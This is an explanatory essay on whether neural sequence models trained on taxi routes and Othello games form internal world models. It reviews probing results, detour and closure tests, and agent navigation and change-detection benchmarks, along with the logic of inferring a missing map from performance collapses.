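Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the new analysis as of early December 2026. Because they define success by outputs, they could answer that the random-walk model still generates invalid routes, whatever the internal evidence shows. But that evidence does undermine the stronger interpretation that the model's errors reveal an incoherent map inside it.

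The two models trained on shortest paths did much worse on the same measurements:

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections for which teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Street probe accuracy | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
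| Median error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

In these two models, only the compass, which gives the destination's direction, works nearly as well as in the random-walk model. Combined with the patterns typical of shortest routes, it might be enough for ordinary trips. The evidence that these two models have a usable map is weak, so the 2024 conclusion largely holds for them.

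The 12.7% figure is far below the 91% accuracy of the 2024 position probe on the shortest-path model, partly because the two numbers measure different things. The 91% is an average over examples, so busy intersections count for more. The 12.7% is the share of intersections that the decoder gets right at least 90% of the time. A decoder that was right 85% of the time at every intersection would score 85% on the first measure and zero on the second.

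The results also depend on the method used to read the taxi's position from the activations. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues located the taxi 92.3% of the time with a trained probe, close to the 2024 result, and 53.9% of the time with difference in means. A trained probe can learn to ignore variation that simple averages leave in. But when the researchers used the probe's directions for teleportation, the edit worked in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for difference in means and 2.5% with no edit. The model's activations contain the taxi's position, but the probe's directions influence the next turn less than the difference-in-means directions do.

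These low scores don't prove that the shortest-path models have no map. The researchers developed their methods on the random-walk model, and another model could store positions in a form that averages miss. The step-by-step study of failures also covers only the random-walk model, so the new analysis doesn't explain the taxi study's best-known result, the shortest-path model's fall from 99% to 69% when the tester forced one turn in a hundred.

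## What makes a model better at recovering from detours?

Changing the training routes has made the largest difference so far. When the tester overrides 1% of turns, a model trained on shortest paths completes 69% of its trips, while one trained on random walks completes 99%. Researchers have also changed the network's architecture and what it has to predict during training, but the gains were smaller and less certain.

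### What shortest paths leave out

*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) proves that when a taxi is partway along a shortest path, the rest of that path is the shortest way to finish. If a shorter ending existed, the whole route could have used it. Taxis in the shortest-path data therefore never have to correct a mistake, and they never pass through the same intersection twice, because cutting out the loop would shorten the trip.

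The data may still include the state that a forced turn leads to. In the nine-intersection city, a taxi going from 7 to 3 and forced north at 8 ends up at 5, heading for 3. The 72 stored routes include that state, with the right continuation, E, N, but only after the beginnings "5 3" and "4 3 E". The sequence "7 3 E N" never occurs, and nothing in training requires a model to treat it as another way of arriving at 5.

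Random walks contain far more of these histories. With two exits at every intersection, there are 1,024 ways to make the first ten moves from a given start. The random-walk set has about 20,000 trips per starting intersection, so nearly all of them should occur, typically more than a dozen times each. Shortest paths allow only one route to each place (exact ties are rare), so on a regular two-way grid there are at most 40 ten-move beginnings per start. After 20 moves, a random walk has about a million possible beginnings, far too many for 20,000 trips to cover. A network that still predicts legal turns at that point can't be relying on memorized beginnings.

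For a given intersection and destination, shortest-path data always show the same exit, so a model can predict it without learning the others. But random walks use every exit, so a model must learn all of them to predict the routes well.

Random walks seldom end far from where they started, so training on them gives a model little practice with a taxi that has driven a long way and is still far from its destination.

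### The same contrast in Othello

The two Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested came from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained transformers to predict moves in the game. The paper trained the championship model on 80% of the games it collected from two online sources, 7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other. It trained the synthetic model on 20 million generated games in which the moves were legal but followed no strategy.

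Vafa and colleagues forced moves on both models as they had forced turns on the taxi models. The table gives the percentage of games that stayed legal to the end, with standard errors of up to 5 points:

| Version | Training games | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Championship | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | Synthetic | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Adversarial | Championship | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
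| Adversarial | Synthetic | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The paper's claim that the championship model "fails immediately" is a little too strong. Championship games last 59.8 moves on average, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), so about 55% of them should have no substitutions at the 1% rate. Scores of 66% and 70% imply that the model completed between a quarter and a third of the games that did have one, give or take about 11 points. Othello is more forgiving than the taxi test in one respect, because a game has no destination to reach.

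The synthetic model also did much better on the consistency tests, scoring 0.98 on compression against 0.00 for the championship model. But Vafa and colleagues took the boards for these tests from random games, which resemble the synthetic model's training data and not the championship model's, so the synthetic model may have done better partly because the boards were more familiar.

The synthetic model had almost 180 times as many training games, so we can't tell from Othello alone whether it recovered better because its games were random or because it had more of them. The taxi results suggest that more data isn't enough by itself, since the noisy-shortest-path model had a much larger training set but was no better at recovering from forced turns.

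### Predicting the next internal state

An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have to keep a running summary of the trip. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a Microsoft Research paper from November 2025, adds a training objective that encourages the model to keep one.

Let hₜ be the network's final internal state after t tokens. During training, a small second network takes hₜ and the token that comes next, and predicts hₜ₊₁. It can then use its own prediction, ĥₜ₊₁, and the following token to predict hₜ₊₂, and so on. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

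L = L_token + λ₁L_state + λ₂L_KL

L_state = average of SmoothL1(hₜ₊ᵢ, ĥₜ₊ᵢ) over i = 1, …, d

L_token is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions. L_state measures the distance between the actual and predicted states, using a formula that behaves like squared error for small gaps and absolute error for large ones. L_KL measures how much the next-token probabilities calculated from the predicted state differ from those from the actual state. For the taxi models, the researchers set d = 8, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. They discard the small network after training, so the finished model generates routes as usual.

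A network could make its internal states easy to predict by making them all identical. To discourage this, the training procedure treats the actual state as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction to match it.

The aim is for hₜ to become a belief state, a summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does:

P(future | hₜ) = P(future | x₁, …, xₜ)

For a taxi on a random walk, the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far would be enough to predict the rest of the sequence. The paper proves that if the next-token and next-state predictions are both exact, hₜ must be a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. The state just before the last token is enough to predict that token. If hₜ₊₁ is enough to predict everything after it, then hₜ is too, because one can calculate from hₜ the probability of each possible next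 token and the hₜ₊₁ that would follow it.

Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a map. A complete list of the moves so far is also a belief state under this definition, and the next list is easy to predict from the current list and the next move. A network that kept such a list could meet both conditions and still represent two routes to the same intersection quite differently. Any pressure to merge these representations has to come from practical limits, such as the fixed size of hₜ and the simplicity of the second network.

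The researchers trained four models on random walks, with the same main network but different objectives. They tested each with 75% of turns replaced at random:

| Objective | Valid trips, undisturbed | Valid trips, 75% forced | Compression | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85% | 0.65 | 160 |
| Several tokens, predicted separately | 98.1% | 95% | 0.64 | 58 |
| Several tokens, predicted jointly | 97.1% | 87% | 0.32 | 216 |
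| Next internal state | 98.7% | 95% | 0.71 | 53 |

The last column estimates how many dimensions the internal states occupy. Next-latent prediction produced the most compact states, and its detour score was ten points higher than with ordinary training. But multi-token prediction, which predicts several tokens separately, did just as well on detours, so the gain isn't specific to predicting internal states. If each detour score comes from about 100 trips, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the ten-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors.

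These results also weaken the link that Vafa and colleagues drew between their consistency tests and performance on detours. The model with by far the lowest compression score, 0.32, handled forced turns slightly better than the ordinary model. The multi-token model had almost the same compression score as the ordinary model but scored ten points higher on detours.

Beckmann and colleagues also tested the next-token and next-latent models on the harsher adversarial version, again at 75%. The next-token model completed 77.5% of trips and the next-latent model 78.5%. With 1,000 trips each, the difference has a standard error of nearly two points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. Although next-latent training didn't noticeably increase completed trips under this heavy adversarial forcing, it did improve the internal measurements. The street probe's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.8%,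 and the share of steps on long trips at which the model lost track of its position fell from 0.56% to 0.24%.

### Keeping longer predictions on real streets

Multi-token prediction can also teach a network steps that don't exist. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, from April 2026, shows this with a tiny model of five places and two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. The model learned only the steps in the data when trained to predict one step ahead, but training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurs. C and D both lead to E, so learning about one affected the other.

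The paper's remedy, latent semantic enhancement, ties each prediction to the route that leads there. Let ĥₙ,ₖ be the internal state from which the network, after n tokens, predicts the token k steps ahead. The loss is

L = L_tokens + 0.1 Σ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − hₙ₊ₖ₋₁‖² + 0.1 Σ ‖ĥₙ,ₖ − E(uₙ₊ₖ)‖²

The sums run over k = 2, …, K, where K is the number of tokens predicted. The network reaches the state hₙ₊ₖ₋₁ after reading the real moves in between, so training ĥₙ,ₖ to be closer to it discourages shortcuts. E(uₙ₊ₖ) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the target token.

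The enhancement works only partly. On an artificial street network with 100 places, a model trained the ordinary way assigned an illegal shortcut an average probability of 0.0022%. Training to predict four tokens ahead raised this to 0.0133%. Adding the enhancement lowered it to 0.0082%, which is still almost four times the figure for ordinary training.

For the taxi test, the researchers trained on shortest paths, made 30 passes through the data and forced 1% of turns:

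| Objective | Valid trips |
|---|---|
| Next token | 69.2% |
| Four tokens | 70.8% |
| Eight tokens | 71.6% |
| Four tokens, enhanced | 72.7% |
| Eight tokens, enhanced | 73.3% |

About 68% of trips have no forced turns at this rate, so only the other 32% had room to improve. The 4.1-point gain is about an eighth of that. By the trip-length formula, the success rate on trips with forced turns rose from about 4% to 16%.

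Even that gain is only about two standard errors. The scores rise with each change in the table, but each increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference. Without the enhancement, eight-token prediction accounts for more than half of the total gain.

### Narrower networks and longer training

A smaller network can recover from forced turns better than a much larger one. The Microsoft researchers' next-token model has 48 layers, like the original random-walk model, but it represents each token with 384 numbers instead of 1,600 and has 88 million parameters. On the adversarial test at 75%, Beckmann and colleagues measured 63.1% for the original model and 77.5% for the smaller one.

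The narrow model tracks the taxi better than the wide one. On long trips it slipped at about a third as many steps, and it corrected 91% of its slips within five moves, compared with 68% for the wide model. Its map doesn't appear to be better. The street probe was right 81.9% of the time on the narrow model and 89.2% on the wide one, and teleportation worked in most scenes for 88.5% of intersections on the narrow model and 94.0% on the wide one. Their compression scores were almost identical, at 0.523 and 0.524.

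Width may not be the cause, though. The narrow model made six passes through the training data and the wide one made only one. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a narrow model themselves and tested it along the way:

| Training updates | Exact set of legal moves | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Detour success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 29.0% |
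| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 77.0% |

At this batch size, one pass through the data takes roughly 70,000 updates. The narrow model had reached 59.5% before the end of its first pass, and it probably finished that pass between 59.5% and 77%. The wide model's 63.1% after one pass falls in that range, so longer training could explain most or all of the gap. A fair comparison would train both shapes on the same number of tokens with the same batch size.

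After 10,000 updates, the model had learned nearly all the legal moves but still failed 71% of its detour trips. Most of the later improvement came as the model's position became easier to decode. This fits the finding that the wide model fails largely because it loses track of the taxi's position.

The theoretical case for depth is clearer. To locate the taxi, a network has to combine the effects of many moves in order, but each layer processes all tokens in parallel. If each layer could merge neighbouring pairs of results, combining 64 moves would take at least six layers, because halving 64 six times gives 1. Real networks are probably less efficient than that. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, while adding width made almost no difference.

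### Why the scores don't form a league table

The published detour scores come from different tests:

| Source | Training routes | Passes | Forced turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Random walks | 1 | 75%, random | 74% |
| *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* | Random walks | 6 | 75%, random | 85–95% |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Random walks | 1 or 6 | 75%, adversarial | 63.1–78.5% |
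| *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* | Shortest paths | 30 | 1%, random | 69.2–73.3% |

The 73.3% in the last row and the 74% in the first reflect very different abilities, because the testers forced 1% of turns in one case and 75% in the other.

Two scores for the same forcing rate can differ for several reasons at once. With next-token training and 75% random turns, the Microsoft researchers' model scored 85% and Vafa and colleagues' model scored 74%. The Microsoft model was narrower and trained for longer, but its test was also easier, because destinations were at most 50 moves away instead of 100.

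A model's score also depends on how success is defined. On long trips, the wide random-walk model would score about ten points higher if every trip that stays on real streets counted as a success, rather than only those that reach the destination.

### Does training on detours teach the map or the test?

The most direct way to improve a detour score is to include detours in the training data. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* included detours and corrections in the training routes for its artificial street networks, and the resulting models were about 97% accurate. The researchers wanted competent models whose internal states they could study, and were not trying to measure what the detours contributed.

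To create detour examples for the taxi models, one could take a shortest path, force a turn and add the shortest route from where the taxi ends up. In the nine-intersection city, this would produce "7 3 E N E N end", a kind of sequence missing from the shortest-path data. If every intersection offered one alternative exit, a 38-move trip would have 38 variants with one forced turn and 703 with two. Across 2.9 million trips, there would be about 110 million variants with one forced turn and 2 billion with two, so a model would have to generalise from a small sample to cope with several forced turns.

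A model that scores higher after such training might have learned to use its knowledge of the streets, or it might have learned a common correction, such as driving round the block, which works on much of a regular grid. To tell which, a tester could leave detours out of the training data for one irregular district, keep the ordinary trips there, and then force turns in that district. A model that knows the streets and tracks its position should recover, while one that has learned only standard corrections should often fail.

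The random-walk model is the best evidence that varied training can teach a model more than how to pass the detour test. Its training data contained efficient routes only by chance, yet it produced fairly direct routes once Beckmann and colleagues reduced its tendency to wander. Merely getting used to odd turns would not explain that ability.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more trips in which the taxi has already driven a long way and is still far from its destination. This might well raise the random-walk model's detour score. The extra practice would more likely help the model keep track of where it is than improve its map, since the model already encodes nearly all the streets.

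## Do current language models and agents cope when a familiar environment changes?

When a path closes partway through a trip, current AI agents almost never reach the destination. But they also almost never complete long trips without closures, so their failures may have little to do with the closure. The taxi tests avoided this problem because the taxi models were nearly perfect when the tester didn't interfere.

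One advantage of general models over the taxi models for this kind of research is that a tester can tell them about a closure in a plain sentence, without retraining them.

### Blocked doors in written puzzles

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight language models on written puzzles adapted from experiments on human planning. One puzzle describes a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50. The model has to say which room to enter first to make the most money.

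In the detour version, the lobby gets a new door to room 7, which leads through room 8 to room 6. The usual door into room 6 is blocked, so the right answer changes from room 2 to room 7. In the shortcut version, room 7 opens directly into room 6, and nothing is blocked. Other versions swap the connections between rooms or change the amount of money in one room.

The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for three of the models, across several layouts:

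| Puzzle | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Connections change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Rewards change | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 did about as well with a blocked door as without one. Longer paths gave it more trouble. Even when nothing changed, its score fell from 0.99 on one-step paths to 0.82 on two-step paths and 0.55 on three-step paths.

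On layouts with dense clusters of rooms, the models could list which rooms were connected but often couldn't plan a route from that list. More than a fifth of GPT-4's four-step plans included a connection that didn't exist. At its least random setting, it failed all 30 times it was asked for the shortest path to a neighbouring cluster. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand the structure of the puzzles. A model can copy a list of connections from the prompt without understanding it, but the correct lists show that missing information didn't cause the failures.

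These scores are a poor guide to current models, which usually reason at length before they answer. Even in 2023, prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on the shortcut puzzle from 0.56 to 1.00.

Later tests added pictures. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) presents a walk through each of ten layouts as text, as images of a simple map or as first-person views. In each layout, the model has to find a shortcut that the walk doesn't use.

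### A path closes in Hong Kong

*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents walk through a 3D model of Hong Kong built from government map data. Each agent is a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. At every step it receives a first-person view, its task and a text record of the trip so far, and it chooses one action. It can walk for up to two seconds, turn, jump or open a map. The map shows the agent's location and the destination on long trips but never suggests a route.

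The agent cannot pass through walls or buildings. A trip ends when the agent arrives, decides to stop or has taken 150 steps, and it succeeds if the agent finishes within 15 metres of the destination. Human testers completed every task within the same step limit, so all the tasks are possible.

The road-closure task begins as an ordinary trip, although the instructions include a warning that a path may close. After setting off, the agent receives a single notice listing the closed segments, with instructions to open the map and find another way. The closed segments stay marked on the map, and the agent fails the trip if it crosses one after the notice. This matches the announced closure in the earlier table of four designs, except that the announcement comes partway through the trip.

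Ju and colleagues report success and closure compliance, which is the percentage of trips on which the agent respected the closure. The table compares these figures with success on three other kinds of trip: short trips, where the destination is visible from the start; long trips, which cover several streets; and trips where the agent has information about the closures before it sets off.

| Model | Short trips | Long trips | Closure known from start | Closure partway | Closure compliance |
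|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
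| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 26.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 40.0 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models by December 2026, so the table doesn't show what the best available agents can do.

### Did the closure cause the failures?

The models completed too few trips for their success rates to show whether closures made them do worse. The percentages are consistent with 30 closure trips and 80 long trips per model. If those counts are right, the twelve models together completed 2 of 360 trips with a closure partway and 12 of 960 long trips without one. If the closure trips were as hard as ordinary long trips and the closures did no harm, we would expect four or five successes. Chance could easily explain why there were only two.

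A score of zero is especially hard to interpret. A model that completes 1 in 80 long trips has about a two-in-three chance of completing none of 30 long trips with road closures, even if the closures don't affect it.

Even when the agents knew about the closures from the start, they completed 6 of 360 trips (less than 2%), so late notice doesn't explain the failures either.

Closure compliance is more informative because an agent can respect a closure without finishing the trip. The agents respected closures on only 22% of trips, although they had received a notice and could see the closure on the map. Claude Opus 5 did best, complying on 14 of 30 trips, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did worst, complying on 3. With 30 trips per agent, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but most of the smaller gaps between agents could be.

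Ju and colleagues also found that, on closure trips, every model stayed on registered pedestrian paths at least 93% of the time. They conclude that agents keep moving in locally sensible ways after their plan has become obsolete.

That may be right, but an agent could also cross a closed segment because it fails to locate itself on the map. The instructions define each closure as a line between points on the map and mention no barrier in the street or warning when the agent crosses. To obey the notice, the agent has to match that line to the street in front of it. The same models are weak at this kind of task, scoring between 23% and 58% on four-option questions about direction, where guessing would score 25%.

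Compliance can also overstate how well agents adapt, because an agent that stops early or wanders off before it gets near the closed segment complies without replanning. A useful control would be to repeat the trips without the notice and count how often the agents cross the same segment. If they crossed it equally often, the notice would have had no effect on compliance.

Measuring how a road closure affects success requires trips that the agents can usually complete. GPT-5.6 Luna completes 81% of its short trips. If closing a segment on each of 80 such trips lowered its success rate to 60%, the drop would be about three standard errors, and most of it could be attributed to the closures.

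### How the long trips fail

GPT-5.5 completed none of the long trips, even when the city stayed the same. It got at least a fifth closer to the destination at some point on 67.5% of them, but was still that much closer at the end of only 33.8%, so it often lost the progress it had made.

When a hedge blocked its way on one trip, GPT-5.5 found a ramp and crossed a complicated footbridge. On another trip, it tried to cross a road directly towards the destination, met an obstacle in the middle and kept trying to walk forward. The map holder in the nine-intersection city makes a similar mistake when it forgets a failed move and keeps returning to the same closed street. The obstacle in Hong Kong had been there all along, but the agent also needed to revise its plan when a move failed.

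In another test, Ju and colleagues added moving pedestrians to long trips. The models completed 0% to 3.8% of these trips, about as few as without pedestrians. They also collided with a pedestrian on 76% to 90% of trips, so they had trouble avoiding moving obstacles as well as finding the way.

### The same streets at dusk and in the rain

Weather and time of day change how a city looks but not where its paths lead. Ju and colleagues repeated the short trips, and a set of questions about the agent's surroundings, under five conditions. Averaging their results over the twelve models gives these percentages:

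| Condition | Questions answered correctly | Short trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| Cloudy | 64.8 | 46.6 |
| Rain | 62.2 | 43.4 |
| Night | 59.2 | 43.7 |
| Dusk | 56.7 | 44.0 |

Dusk lowered the average score on questions by about ten points, probably because signs and shopfronts were harder to read, but lowered success on short trips by only three points. Some models were affected by the conditions more than others. GPT-5.5 completed between 72.5% and 76.3% of its trips in every condition, while Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 23.8% on a clear day to 12.5% in rain.

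These results don't show that agents cope better with bad weather than with closures. On the short trips, an agent could see its destination from the start, while the closure trips required it to use the map and find another way. A tester would have to apply both changes to the same trips to compare them fairly.

### A new background colour

Some models fail badly when only the environment's appearance changes. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three models on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position on a flat surface.

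Each of these models has two parts. An encoder E turns a picture o into an internal state s, and a predictor P calculates the state that will follow an action a:

sₜ = E(oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ)

A planner then tests sequences of actions on the predictor, without moving anything in the simulation. It begins with 300 sequences, keeps the 30 that should end closest to the goal, generates new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. The agent carries out the 25-step plan before the planner receives a new view of the scene. Each trial lasts at most 50 steps, so the planner has only one chance to correct a bad plan.

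The table shows how often the block reached its goal. In the first row, the starting positions and goals came from expert demonstrations like those in the training data. In the other rows, they came from an agent moving at random.

| Test | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert positions, normal appearance | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Random positions, normal appearance | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
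| New background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| New agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| New block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| New agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| New agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| New block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

The second row is the right baseline for the visual changes because its starting positions and goals were already unlike those in training. That difference alone lowered LeWorldModel's success rate from 94% to 50.8%. Changing the background colour as well lowered it to 6%.

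The background doesn't affect how the block moves, so this failure doesn't show that the predictor had learned the wrong rules. The encoder may have misread the scene and given the predictor a wrong starting state. That would resemble the taxi model's localisation failures, in which it chose sensible moves for the wrong intersection. A tester could check this by giving the predictor the state that the encoder produces for the same scene with its normal background. If planning recovered, the fault would lie in the encoder.

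LeWorldModel's results with other background colours also suggest that it relied on appearance. Its success rate stayed high for backgrounds close to the original white and for shades of green, the colour of the target, but collapsed for strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suggest the model depends on particular contrasts between the background and the objects.

Changes in size and shape are harder to interpret because they can affect how the agent and the block touch. A model that fails after such a change may have misread the picture or predicted the contact wrongly. PLDM's success rate barely changed with a new agent shape, going from 50.8% to 52%, but fell to 8% with a new agent colour.

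DINO-WM's success rate fell by only two percentage points when the agent or the block changed colour. Its encoder comes from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, which may have made it less sensitive to colour. But its success rate was only 20% before the colours changed, so it could not fall much further. Most of the percentages are consistent with about 50 trials each, which is too few to measure a two-point difference.

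Prediction error was as poor a guide to success as next-token accuracy was for the taxi models. Maes and colleagues found that the errors of LeWorldModel and PLDM largely overlapped between successful and failed trials, so a model could predict about as well when its plan failed as when it worked.

The agents in Hong Kong may have coped better with changes of appearance than the Push-T models because their models had seen far more varied images. The Push-T models, apart from DINO-WM's encoder, learned the task from one set of demonstrations. This explanation would fit the taxi results, where varied training routes made the biggest difference. But the Hong Kong and Push-T studies use different tasks and very different models, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

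### Noticing that a rule has changed

An agent that is notified of a closure doesn't have to detect the change itself. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested whether agents can notice an unannounced change. In their general method, WorldTest, an agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. It then faces a task that depends on what it has learned.

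AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, which include simple games and simulations of things like plant growth. Each world has three tasks:

- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes at some point, and the agent has to identify the moment. It gets full credit for the exact step, partial credit for a later one and nothing for an earlier one.
- In prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden, and chooses which of six images shows the hidden part of the last frame.
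- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Only change detection alters the rules, so the other two tasks show how well an agent understands the original world. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Change detection | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
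| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of these models, beats all the others at prediction and planning by at least 14 points. But its score for change detection is no better than those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out in 2025. Models can evidently improve at understanding a fixed world without improving at noticing changes to it. The evidence is limited, since there are only 43 problems of each kind and the five older models attempted each problem only once.

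Across the six models, prediction and planning scores also track practical coding skill more closely than change detection scores do. Their rank correlations with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, are 0.99 and 0.90, compared with 0.26 for change detection. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern matches Claude Opus 4.6's uneven results.

People did much better than the five older models on all three tasks, but the comparison favours people. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because many online participants made little effort. The human score therefore represents a better-than-average attempt, whereas each model's score came from a single attempt.

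People may have done better partly because of how they explored. They often reset the world and then repeated much of what they had just done, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one action. The overlap between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Claude Sonnet 4 never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

Poor exploration can look like a failure to adapt, as one of Claude Sonnet 4's logs shows. The model was exploring a world with a single blue cell, which got stuck at the left edge of the grid. The model repeated the same few moves, recorded no reset, and concluded that the cell could move only horizontally. During the test, the cell moved up and down. This was a prediction task, so the rules hadn't changed, and the model had failed to discover the vertical movement while exploring.

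Warrier and colleagues also found that models often detected a contradiction between the test and the rules they had learned, but still predicted using the old rules.

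## What does a collapse prove, and what would survival prove?

A model that notices a changed rule and still predicts from the old one has failed, but not because it lacked the information. Cases like this are awkward for the usual interpretation of perturbation tests, which moves from a fall in accuracy to a missing world model. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

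1. The model does its task almost perfectly in familiar conditions and fails after a small change.
2. The task is still possible after the change, and the model has all the information it needs.
3. A model with a coherent world model would succeed in those circumstances.
4. Therefore, the model has no coherent world model.

The shortest-path taxi model fits the first premise well, but the agents in Hong Kong don't, because they rarely completed long trips even when every path was open. The second premise holds for forced turns, which appear in the model's input and always leave a route to the destination. It doesn't hold for silent closures, because a model with a perfect map of the old city would fail as often as one that had memorized a list of routes.

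The third premise is the weak one, because a map is only one of the things a successful trip requires:

map + position on it + a plan + inputs the model can process → success

A failed trip shows that something on the left is missing, but not what.

How much a collapse should count against a map depends on how often models with maps collapse too. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has a map or lacks one, and that 95% of models without maps would collapse. If only 10% of models with maps would also collapse, then seeing a collapse lowers the probability of a map from 50% to about 10%. If 60% of them would, it lowers the probability only to 39%. (These rates are invented, and nobody has tested enough models to estimate the real ones.)

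### The case for the inference

Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem by defining success by outputs. Their definition covers every possible history, including those with forced turns, so a model that prefers an illegal move after a forced turn hasn't recovered the street network. The third premise becomes true by definition. (A taxi that wanders legally until it runs out of moves is an exception, because it has broken no rule.)

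But the conclusion then no longer explains the failure. Vafa and colleagues call the detour failures "a consequence of their incoherent world models". If incoherence means generating invalid sequences, an illegal move after a detour is an example of incoherence, not a consequence of it. Incoherence can explain the illegal moves only if it is something inside the model that causes them, and then the third premise needs evidence.

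Beckmann and colleagues looked for a map inside five taxi models. In the three trained on random walks, they could reliably read the taxi's position at nearly every intersection, and these models completed between 63% and 79% of trips in the harshest detour test. In the two trained on shortest paths, they could reliably read it at fewer than one intersection in five, and these models completed almost no trips. Among these five, the models that collapsed were the ones with poor maps. But the two groups were also trained on different routes, so the comparison can't show whether the poor maps caused the collapse.

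The psychologist Gary Marcus is known for a broader version of the argument. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, a critical reply, summarises his view as saying that GPT makes ridiculous mistakes no human would make, that anyone who could model the world would never make them, and that GPT therefore lacks this skill and works more like a giant lookup table. The essay replies that people don't have tidy world models either, but messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. It adds that a five-year-old did only a little better than GPT on the same questions.

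Marcus's premise, as summarised there, is too strong because it says "never". People who know a city well still get lost in it. It is more plausible that a good world model makes such mistakes rarer, but this weaker premise supports only a comparison between systems. Under it, one ridiculous mistake proves very little, though a fall from 99% to 69% still needs an explanation.

MIT's article extends the conclusion to large language models. According to its summary, even the strongest ones lack an accurate model of the world. But the detour tests used transformers trained from scratch on taxi routes or Othello games. The large language models in the same study were given only seating puzzles, so their inconsistent answers are separate evidence.

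### Competence and performance

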